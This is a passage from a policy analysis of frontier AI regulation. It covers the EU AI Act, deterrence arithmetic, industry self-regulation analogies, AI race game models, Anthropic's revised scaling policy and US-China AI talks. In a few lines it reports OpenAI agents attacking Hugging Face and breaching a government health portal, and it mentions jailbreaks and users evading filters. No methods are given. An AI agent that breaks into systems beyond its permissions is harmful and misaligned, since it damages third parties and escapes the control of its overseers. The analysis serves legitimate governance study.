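The European Union has already put much of this approach into law. Its AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, with heavier duties for models that carry "systemic risk". The act presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold, regardless of the provider's revenue. Its definition of systemic risk is also broader than California's definition of catastrophic risk. It includes large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, with no minimum number of deaths.

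A company that offers such a model in the EU must:

- test it with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Unlike SB 53, the AI Act requires the developer to reduce the risk, so a company that follows its own plan can still break the law if the plan is weak.

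These duties are very general, and a Code of Practice supplies the detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show compliance until the EU has formal technical standards. Companies that don't sign must show that they meet the same duties by other adequate means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

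That chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each, the company defines levels of risk, decides which are acceptable and leaves a safety margin. It may develop or release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. It also sends the AI Office a report on each model, explaining its tests, its safeguards and why it decided to proceed. Deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms. Companies have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody gets hurt.

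The Code is less of a state-set standard than it first appears, because each company still decides how much risk is too much. This lets methods improve without a new law, which partly addresses the worry about freezing them, but it again allows companies to set themselves easy targets. Unlike in California, a regulator in Europe can reject the company's judgment and act on its own.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a company to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU, or have the company withdraw or recall it. The Commission can fine a company for breaking its duties, giving it misleading information or refusing access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million,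 whichever is higher.

The Commission's power is strongest over sales in Europe. If it bars a model from that market, the developer loses customers but can still use the model in its San Francisco offices. California's proposals therefore matter even to people who think the European law is better, because several of the largest developers have their headquarters there.

### Why a delay can cost more than a fine

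A company that considers only the fine is better off complying when the chance of paying the fine multiplied by the size of the fine exceeds the cost of complying (q × F > C).

Anthropic said in May 2026 that its revenue was running at $47 billion a year. At that rate, it takes in SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million in about 11 minutes. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $1.4 billion, or 11 days of revenue.

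If a safeguard again leaves a company $150 million short, California would need to prove 150 separate violations and win the maximum $1 million fine for each to match that amount. A European fine of $1.4 billion would outweigh the $150 million once the chance of paying it exceeded about 11%. That threat is weaker for a company growing as fast as Anthropic, because the Commission calculates the fine from the previous year's turnover. The €15 million minimum provides some deterrent for a young company with almost no sales, but hardly any for one that has raised billions.

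Even the larger fine may not deter a company when compliance takes time. Suppose a new model would add a fifth to that $47 billion, or about $180 million a week, and the required tests take eight weeks. By skipping them, the company would bring in about $1.45 billion of extra revenue, slightly more than the maximum European fine, which it might never have to pay. The cost of running the model would reduce the gain, but a company with even odds of escaping punishment could still profit from skipping the tests.

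If a regulator can hold the release until the company finishes the tests, skipping them no longer saves eight weeks. The company loses those eight weeks anyway, plus any time it spends arguing. A hold also gives the company a strong reason to hand over evidence quickly, whereas a company facing a fine can keep selling its model while lawyers dispute the evidence for years. And because a delay costs the company more when the model is more valuable, lawmakers don't have to guess how large a penalty needs to be.

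A power to delay also works on a company that could never pay for the damage, because officials can use it before any damage occurs. They must still notice the missing tests and be willing to act against a popular product. California's emergency order would seldom help here, since it requires an imminent threat. The recommendation for authority to make companies take corrective action is more useful for an ordinary failure to test. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, singled out that recommendation in the Governor of California's collection of reactions.

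If the 19-day federal shutdown had stopped all of Anthropic's sales at the May rate, it would have cost the company about $2.4 billion in revenue, well above the maximum European fine. The actual loss must have been smaller, because the order covered only the frontier models. OpenAI also limited access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks during the same period, although the federal review was officially voluntary. De Mooy thinks developers probably went along because resisting would have been worse for them than complying. If she is right, officials who can delay a product can change when and how a company releases it without collecting any fines. It is much harder to know whether those delays made anyone safer, because the government has kept its review framework secret.

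## The case for relying on the developers' own norms

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. In the meantime, Anthropic published the first safety framework and reached the third version of it. Legislatures can move faster than the EU did, and SB 53 took effect about three months after Newsom signed it. But changing a statute usually means passing another one, whereas a company can change its own policy in weeks if its leaders agree.

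Speed matters because knowledge about AI goes out of date. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told reporters in September 2026 that the proposals of a House task force on AI had been "rendered obsolete", partly by advances in the technology. The task force had published them less than two years earlier. A company that finds one of its safety tests too easy can replace it before the next release. The same freedom lets a company weaken a promise quickly, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its promise to pause.

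Developers also know more about their systems than legislators do. The director of the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit through which large AI companies work together on safety, told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that models' new hacking skills had followed a long trend, but that few policymakers had been aware of it. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026) includes as evidence a forecast from early 2025 that the best score on a programming test would rise from about 60% to 87% in a year. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and one soon reached 93%. Researchers outside the big companies made and published that forecast, so legislators could have known about the trend too. It is much harder for legislators to know which of a company's filters users have learned to evade, or how often its monitoring software raises a false alarm.

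### The race to the top

Anthropic's leaders also argue that one company's safeguards can push rivals to adopt them too, a process they call a "race to the top". Dario Amodei, the chief executive, explained it in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. One company adopts a safeguard first and pays for it alone. If its models still sell, rivals can no longer claim that the safeguard would ruin them. Recruits and customers ask the rivals why they don't have it, and eventually the rivals copy it. The first company loses its advantage, but Amodei counts that as success. His example was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Anthropic paid for this research for years without getting a product from it, and other companies later expanded their own work on it.

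Safeguards can become more affordable as developers improve them, as Anthropic's filters against weapons questions did. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested small models that read a chatbot's inputs and outputs and block dangerous ones. The filters added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the chatbot and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. About a year later, the company reported a version that added only about 1% to the computing needed. That makes it hard for a rival to reject the filters as too expensive, which it could plausibly have done with the first version.

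Anthropic released a model with such filters in May 2025, and OpenAI launched an agent with automated monitors for dangerous biology that July. OpenAI might have built its monitors without Anthropic's example, because its own framework already called for such safeguards. Safety frameworks spread in a similar order, with OpenAI publishing one three months after Anthropic and Google DeepMind five months after that. Most of the other companies published theirs after governments had asked for them, so they are weaker evidence that a good example was enough to make companies act.

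The argument is strongest for safeguards that turn out to cost developers little. If a leading company holds back a model for six months and loses customers, its rivals learn that caution can lose them business. The company setting the example also has to remain competitive, because nobody will feel pressure to copy a laboratory whose models don't sell.

### What state rules might cost

The Trump administration and free-market critics of regulation make a separate argument, that state rules do more harm than they prevent. This argument doesn't depend on developers being conscientious. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump complained that 50 different sets of rules would make compliance harder, especially for start-ups. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told a House subcommittee in May 2025 that legislators around the country were already considering more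 than 1,000 bills on AI.

Some of these critics' best evidence comes from European privacy law. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They estimated that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the number of new ones. Users never knew about the missing apps they would have liked, so this kind of loss rarely comes up in political debate.

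But the privacy regulation covered almost everyone who wrote an app, while SB 53's heavier duties don't apply to smaller companies. SB 53 also overlaps with New York's law, so a company that complies with one will spend less to comply with the other. Even if 50 laws each cost a large developer $5 million a year, the total would be $250 million a year. That would be worth spending if the laws together cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by more than a quarter of a percentage point. The critics doubt that legislators can achieve even this, and nobody has measurements that would settle the matter.

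The administration's larger worry is that rules could delay American models. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," Trump said at the White House in September 2026, as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. On this view, the country could lose its lead over China, which would matter far more than the cost of compliance. This argument is stronger against powers to halt a model than against disclosure requirements, since a company can publish a safety framework without delaying a model.

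Trump also thinks existing agencies can deal with misuse. Duball reports that he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as able to catch people who use models for harm. It is less clear whom these agencies would arrest if a model attacked a hospital without anyone telling it to.

### What the companies have promised

Since 2023 the large developers have made four main sets of joint promises.

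| | Companies | Main promises |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven at first, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta; 16 a year later | Test models before release, partly with outside experts; protect unreleased model weights; share information about risks; report publicly on what models can and can't do |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 at first, including Mistral in France, Samsung in South Korea and Zhipu in China | Publish a safety framework by February 2025; define which risks would be intolerable; don't build or release a model if safeguards can't keep it below that level |
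| Frontier Model Forum agreement, March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI | Tell one another about weaknesses in models, attempts to steal or tamper with them, and dangerous new capabilities |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Set up internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by the board |

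The companies presented the 2023 commitments as temporary, to last until regulation covered roughly the same issues. They were also general enough that a company could meet most of them without changing its release plans. The Seoul commitments went further because they included a promise to hold back a model if its risks were intolerable, though each company still decided which risks met that description.

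The Frontier Model Forum's more routine work includes helping members share weaknesses in their models. *FMF Information Sharing* explains that these include "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. If one company shares a jailbreak that works on several models, its rivals can fix theirs before criminals find it. A company gives up little by helping a rival in this way, and everyone benefits if rivals return the favour. The Forum's *Progress Update* (2026) reported that members had shared such information and used it to improve safety. Outsiders can't check this, because the channel is private.

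By June 2026 the Forum had also allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations, a small sum for such large members. Meserole asked the government for clearer guidance on what rivals may tell one another under antitrust law, which forbids many agreements between competitors. A court is unlikely to object to developers sharing a jailbreak, but it might object to an agreement among the largest developers to delay their next models.

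### The White House Accord

Trump and six technology executives signed the Accord on 29 September 2026. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

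The text fills one page. Each company undertakes to:

- monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, with controls for cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems;
- give an internal team the job of checking that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls;
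- have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and make sure that managers act on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and left open the possibility of turning the four steps into law.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties and no federal agency supervises it. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the companies need not publish their audits and that the text doesn't define which auditors count as independent. A company could therefore have its controls audited by the consultants who designed them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Her firm sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them, but the text clearly lacks a definition of independence.

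Trump said the companies are "really going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). But the accord's text gives no company the right to inspect another or read its audit.

The week after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported. Administration officials met the six companies on 3 December to set deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed that by 31 December it would form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

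The companies took about two months to agree on dates, none of which had passed at the time of the meeting. If they keep to those dates, they will have gone from a one-page text to working auditors in three months, much faster than Illinois, whose audit law takes effect in 2028. It would still be unclear what the auditors will be allowed to examine.

### Nuclear operators and chemical companies

Other industries have tried to police themselves after a disaster, and researchers have studied two American cases closely.

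In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the companies that ran American nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because the operators believed that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry, however well the other companies ran theirs.

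Roughly every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies. The team spends about two weeks watching people work. INPO then grades the plant and keeps the report confidential. For years its president announced the grades at an annual meeting of chief executives, so the head of a badly run company had to hear its grade in front of his peers. A poor grade could also raise a company's insurance premiums, because the industry's mutual insurer took INPO's findings into account when setting them.

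INPO still needed a regulator. It criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the owner did little. In March 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then told the owner's board that its managers had failed, and the company's chairman and president soon left. INPO's warnings carried much more weight once the regulator had shut the plant.

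Emergency shutdowns at American reactors fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. INPO can't take all the credit, since the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island.

In 1988, four years after the Bhopal disaster, the chemical industry's main American trade association launched Responsible Care, which committed members to codes of practice on pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. The association made participation a condition of membership, but at first it sent no outside inspectors, and it didn't expel companies that ignored the codes.

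Andrew King and Michael Lenox measured the results of Responsible Care in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used Toxics Release Inventory data for 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each factory's releases with those expected from a factory of its size in the same line of business. Companies that were dirtier than their peers were more likely to join. Once the programme was running, members improved no faster than non-members, and some tests suggested they improved more slowly.

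King and Lenox's explanation is that members could share in the programme's good name without doing the work. Their method relies on factories' own reports, and it would miss any benefit if Responsible Care had also pushed non-members to clean up. But Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger also found no benefit when they compared members' plants with similar plants elsewhere. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%.

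The same two economists got a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they estimated that Responsible Care cut the likelihood of an accident by 69%. A plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion wrecks the company's own factory, whereas most of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. If AI follows the same pattern, developers' norms will work best against dangers that also hurt the developer, such as the theft of model weights, and least well against those that almost entirely hurt other people, such as a model helping someone make a pathogen.

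### How AI developers compare

These cases suggest that self-regulation works only if members share a reputation, expect to be penalized for breaking the rules, and are few enough to monitor one another.

AI developers clearly meet the first condition. Six companies signed the Accord, while more than 50 were operating or building nuclear plants when INPO began. But INPO's members included every operator, and nobody could run a reactor without a federal licence, whereas a company can train a frontier model without signing anything. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Forum but did not sign the Accord, xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord but do not belong to the Forum, and Chinese developers are in neither.

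AI developers meet the second condition only in part. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, politicians demanded action from the whole industry, so one company's failure did hurt the others. But AI developers compete for the same customers, whereas most nuclear operators of the 1980s sold electricity in separate territories and had no reason to hide a good idea from one another. If an accident drives a bank away from OpenAI, Anthropic may win the contract, so rivals have less reason to help one another avoid accidents.

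The third condition is mostly missing. The Accord's signatories face no known consequence for a bad audit, and a company can leave by announcing it. Insurers have not taken on the role they have in nuclear power. Federal officials can be harsh, as the 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's models showed, but they have not tied such penalties to the Accord, so a company that skips its audit can't tell whether it risks a shutdown or no penalty.

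State and European law could fill part of the gap. If a large developer includes its Accord audit in the safety framework that SB 53 requires, California can sue it if it skips the audit. The European Commission can also restrict a model's sale. Developers' norms would then have backing similar to what a regulator gave INPO, but that backing would depend on the kind of law that the Trump administration wants to avoid.

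## The case that competition defeats rules on single companies

SB 53 applies only to companies within California's jurisdiction, and the White House Accord only to the six that signed it. Campaigners for a worldwide ban on superintelligence and officials who want fewer rules for American companies both think that neither measure can work for long. They argue that a developer that takes more care than its rivals will fall behind, and that careless developers will build the most powerful systems anyway.

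### A game with two developers

In an invented example, developers A and B each choose whether to rush or to be careful by testing thoroughly before every release. The numbers stand for everything the companies care about, including profit and their share of the harm from any disaster.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A rushes | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

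If B is careful, A gets 4 by rushing and only 3 by being careful. If B rushes, A gets 2 by rushing and only 1 by being careful. A does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So they both rush and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even when neither company is reckless or ignorant.

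Promises don't help, because each company gains 1 by breaking its promise. A law that forbids both companies from rushing helps, because each then gets 3. A penalty for rushing also works if it lowers a company's payoff by more than 1.

Now suppose there is a third developer, C, that the law doesn't reach, and C rushes. If a careful company still gets 1 whenever a rival rushes, A and B get 1 each, less than the 2 they would get with no law and everybody rushing. They have good reason to lobby for repeal or move abroad. The law may still make the world safer, because two of the three developers are careful, but their care achieves little if C builds the model that causes the disaster.

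Real developers play this game again with every release, which gives them another way to avoid rushing. Suppose each company is careful until the other rushes, then rushes in every later round. A company that rushes first gains 1 now and loses 1 in each later round, so it does better to stay careful if each round matters to it more than half as much as the one before. This works only if each company can see what the other is doing. It also fails if a company thinks the next model will decide the race, because it then expects no later rounds in which rushing would hurt it.

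### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race that ends with a single winner. Each of n teams has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

score = c − s

In a simple model of an AI race, each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The probability that this AI succeeds equals the team's safety level, and otherwise it causes a disaster. A team with capability 1.5 and safety 0.9 scores 0.6, so it loses to a team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.3, which scores 0.9. The winner has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

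Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the winner. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. These effects balance when

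s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when they have more rivals or dislike losing more. They take more precautions when μ is high, because skill then decides the race and cutting corners gains them little.

Armstrong and his colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. With e = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

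| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The percentages depend entirely on the chosen numbers and are not forecasts for real AI. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it can lower it when teams know only their own capability, because then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%.

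Knowledge about rivals usually makes the race more dangerous. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team's safety in the model equals its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.5 ahead, with an enmity of 1, takes only half the possible precautions. A law that makes companies publish their models' capabilities could therefore increase the danger by showing rivals how close the race is. But developers can already learn much of that by using one another's products. They know far less about one another's precautions, and knowing more would help careful companies trust each other.

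Several of the model's assumptions make the AI race look worse than it is. The model assumes a single winner, but several companies now sell AI systems of similar quality. It assumes that safety always slows a company down, but some safeguards, such as Anthropic's later filters, impose little burden. It also assumes, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, that a disaster hurts all the companies equally. A careless developer may suffer more than its rivals, through lawsuits or the theft of its own model, which gives it an extra reason to be careful.

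The model also has no government, so we can't conclude from it that rules fail. It does suggest that rules and agreements should aim to reduce enmity between teams. If five teams know nothing about capabilities, halving their enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could lower it by building trust, sharing technology, merging or agreeing on common aims.

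*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a model in which even the risk of a terrible disaster doesn't make companies slow down. If a rival will release a dangerous system anyway, a company that waits suffers the same disaster and also loses the race, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect its choice. The size does affect its choice if its caution would lead the rival to slow down or would make a disaster less likely overall.

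### Anthropic's promise to pause

The clearest real case is a promise Anthropic made in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The promise applied whatever other companies did.

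Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the company writes, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

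The policy has two remaining conditions for a pause, though press accounts often mention only one, a significant lead over competitors. Both conditions concern "highly capable" models, such as models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
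- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

In the intermediate case, a close race with at least one careless competitor, Anthropic does not promise to delay. The two-developer game predicts that everyone will rush in this situation. Anthropic also warns that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It had revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and the July version still has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

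Critics can fairly object that a promise to stop matters only when stopping would hurt the company, so a promise kept only while the company is comfortably ahead loses most of its value. AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026) describes the change as the removal of a founding commitment. It also reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that promises by one company alone no longer made sense, given the competition.

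*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post, defends the change by arguing that Anthropic could always revise its policy. Earlier versions had specifically warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The author, who takes "significant responsibility" for the change, admits that many people nevertheless thought Anthropic had bound itself, and that the company was to blame for this impression.

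If the defence is right, the old promise was weaker than it looked, which is no reason to trust voluntary promises more. But Anthropic's withdrawal of the promise is not conclusive evidence that competition defeats rules on single companies. No rival had yet forced Anthropic to choose between pausing and falling behind, and a company that simply wanted to keep selling could have given the same explanation. Several other developers have also loosened their frameworks, for a mix of reasons.

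Competition seems to have eroded Anthropic's most burdensome promise first, that of an open-ended pause, and left in place others that are far less burdensome. Whatever its rivals do, Anthropic still undertakes to keep filters against biological and chemical weapons at least as strong as its first ones. It will also publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it decides to go ahead largely because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its board must approve the report, which has to explain how the comparison with rivals affected the decision.

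Anthropic still sees a role for rules. Its policy recommends that third parties judge the safety arguments of all relevant frontier developers, and that countries harmonise their standards to avoid a race to the bottom. Dario Amodei also called for coordination among companies and countries in his September 2026 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier".

### The case for an international halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, argue for a worldwide halt in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think nobody knows how to control an AI far more capable than people, so even a careful developer that built one first would cause a catastrophe. In their view, a rule would have to forbid building such a system, not just require tests before release, and it would have to apply everywhere, because a single developer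 outside it could kill everyone.

Governments would need a reason to sign, and fear for their own countries could be one. Let A and B be countries, and suppose each government comes to think that winning a rushed race would probably destroy its own country too. The prize for rushing against a careful rival might then fall from 4 to 2.5. Each country would now prefer to be careful if the other is, because 3 is more than 2.5, but would still prefer to rush if the other rushes, because 2 is more than 1. Each government will hold back if it is confident that the other will, so inspections may achieve more than punishments. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue along these lines in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

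This reasoning only works if governments share the fear. A government that expects to control its own superintelligence still sees a prize of 4. Inspection may also become harder. The largest training runs now need buildings full of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide, but better methods could let a country train a dangerous model with far fewer chips.

Some politicians want the United States to stop first. In November 2026, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, urged Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A pause in one country would leave developers elsewhere free to catch up, so its value would depend on how long that took and what governments did in the meantime.

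### The case for staying ahead of China

Other people start from the same premise and want fewer rules. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which opposes this view, breaks it into two priorities: a country should avoid slowing its own developers, by law or voluntary restraint, and should try to slow its competitors.

The Trump administration is trying to keep American AI laboratories ahead while also restricting China's access to advanced chips. "We must stay ahead," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on CNBC in November 2026 (quoted in Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). He argued that American laboratories at the frontier are the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The same week, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in overseas data centres. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*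 (2026), the most advanced chip that China may buy under licence is still Nvidia's second-tier H200.

This argument works only if American rules would slow developers enough for China to overtake them, and a Chinese lead would be worse than the accidents the rules would prevent. Bessent supported the second point by wrongly claiming that "any SI-based attack that you see comes from these, the Chinese models" ("SI" is the administration's term for AI). OpenAI's agents carried out the July attack on Hugging Face, and VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A lead over China doesn't protect anyone from an American company's accidents.

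Chinese models could still be dangerous if others used them, and a government that led in AI might gain a large military advantage. These are serious reasons to care who is ahead, but they don't show that every safety rule puts the lead at risk.

### How much room the leaders have

Only a few companies train the most capable models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based in California. A rule that binds all three removes much of the pressure they put on one another, even if no foreign company obeys it. The remaining pressure comes from developers further behind, including the Chinese companies that publish many of the strongest open models.

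Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. According to VOA, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, said after the September summit that the United States still had an advantage but that China was close enough to believe it could catch up.

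If new safety tests delayed American models once by eight weeks and Chinese developers kept up their pace, a seven-month lead would shrink from about 30 weeks to 22. Four such delays in a row would eliminate it. Chinese developers might also slow down, because followers learn from the leaders' products and published research. A lead of several months therefore leaves room for tests that take weeks but not for a halt of several years, so supporters of a long halt are right that they need China to take part.

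Rules that protect model weights can even preserve a lead, because a rival that steals the weights catches up at once, however quickly the victim was moving. Limits on chip sales could also give American developers more time for safety work. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making its own chips. If he is right, it is harder to argue that a few weeks of testing would lose the race. But each new restriction may also make Beijing more determined to win, and in Armstrong's model more enmity means more danger. China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the November rules, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

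Governments can also bind foreign developers by regulating access to their own markets. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer models in Europe, wherever they are based. In the three-developer example, C gains 1 by rushing while the others are careful. If rushing would make C lose access to a market worth more than 1 to it, C will be careful too. When a market is larger, more companies will accept its rules to stay in it.

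Control over market access gives regulators much less influence over a company that gives its model away, and none over a military laboratory that sells nothing. Rules tied to market access can therefore cover most of the commercial race, but restraining a secret state project would require an agreement between governments.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). At the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, the two governments announced that they would keep discussing AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel to tell each other about AI incidents. Their official statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the talks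 the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls them the "AI Dialogue". The two governments planned the next exchange for November.

Before leaving for China, Bessent said that this round of talks should also help the two countries share good methods for testing advanced models, Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called for cooperation to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The next day Trump announced that they would create "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details about what these would be or when anyone would negotiate them.

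The most specific result was an agreement between the two leaders, according to Bessent, that AI should not carry out major military actions without human involvement. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and even if both countries keep to it, their developers are as free to race as before.

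The incident channel could affect developers more directly. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country would be a likely reason to use it. But both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share. SB 53's reporting duty does not cover most break-ins of this kind, so the United States would need stronger domestic rules for even this modest agreement to work. This counts against the idea that national rules are pointless without a treaty.

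McGuire thought the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the two countries could manage. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Frudd reported that, after Shenzhen, Trump said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if rules would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". A treaty that halted the development of more capable models would almost certainly not meet that condition.

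## Whether developers keep promises nobody enforces

If governments agree to moderate rules at most, much depends on what developers do when nobody can punish them. A company can usually avoid breaking a promise outright by wording it so loosely that nothing would count as a breach, or by rewriting it before it becomes inconvenient. Researchers have tried to measure these practices, mostly from documents that the companies themselves publish.

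### What companies showed for their promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments of 2023 and 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators that follow the original wording, such as whether a company gives access to model weights only to staff who need it. A company earned a point for an indicator if it had published, by 31 December 2024, enough evidence that it met it. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76%. The whole team settled the rest.

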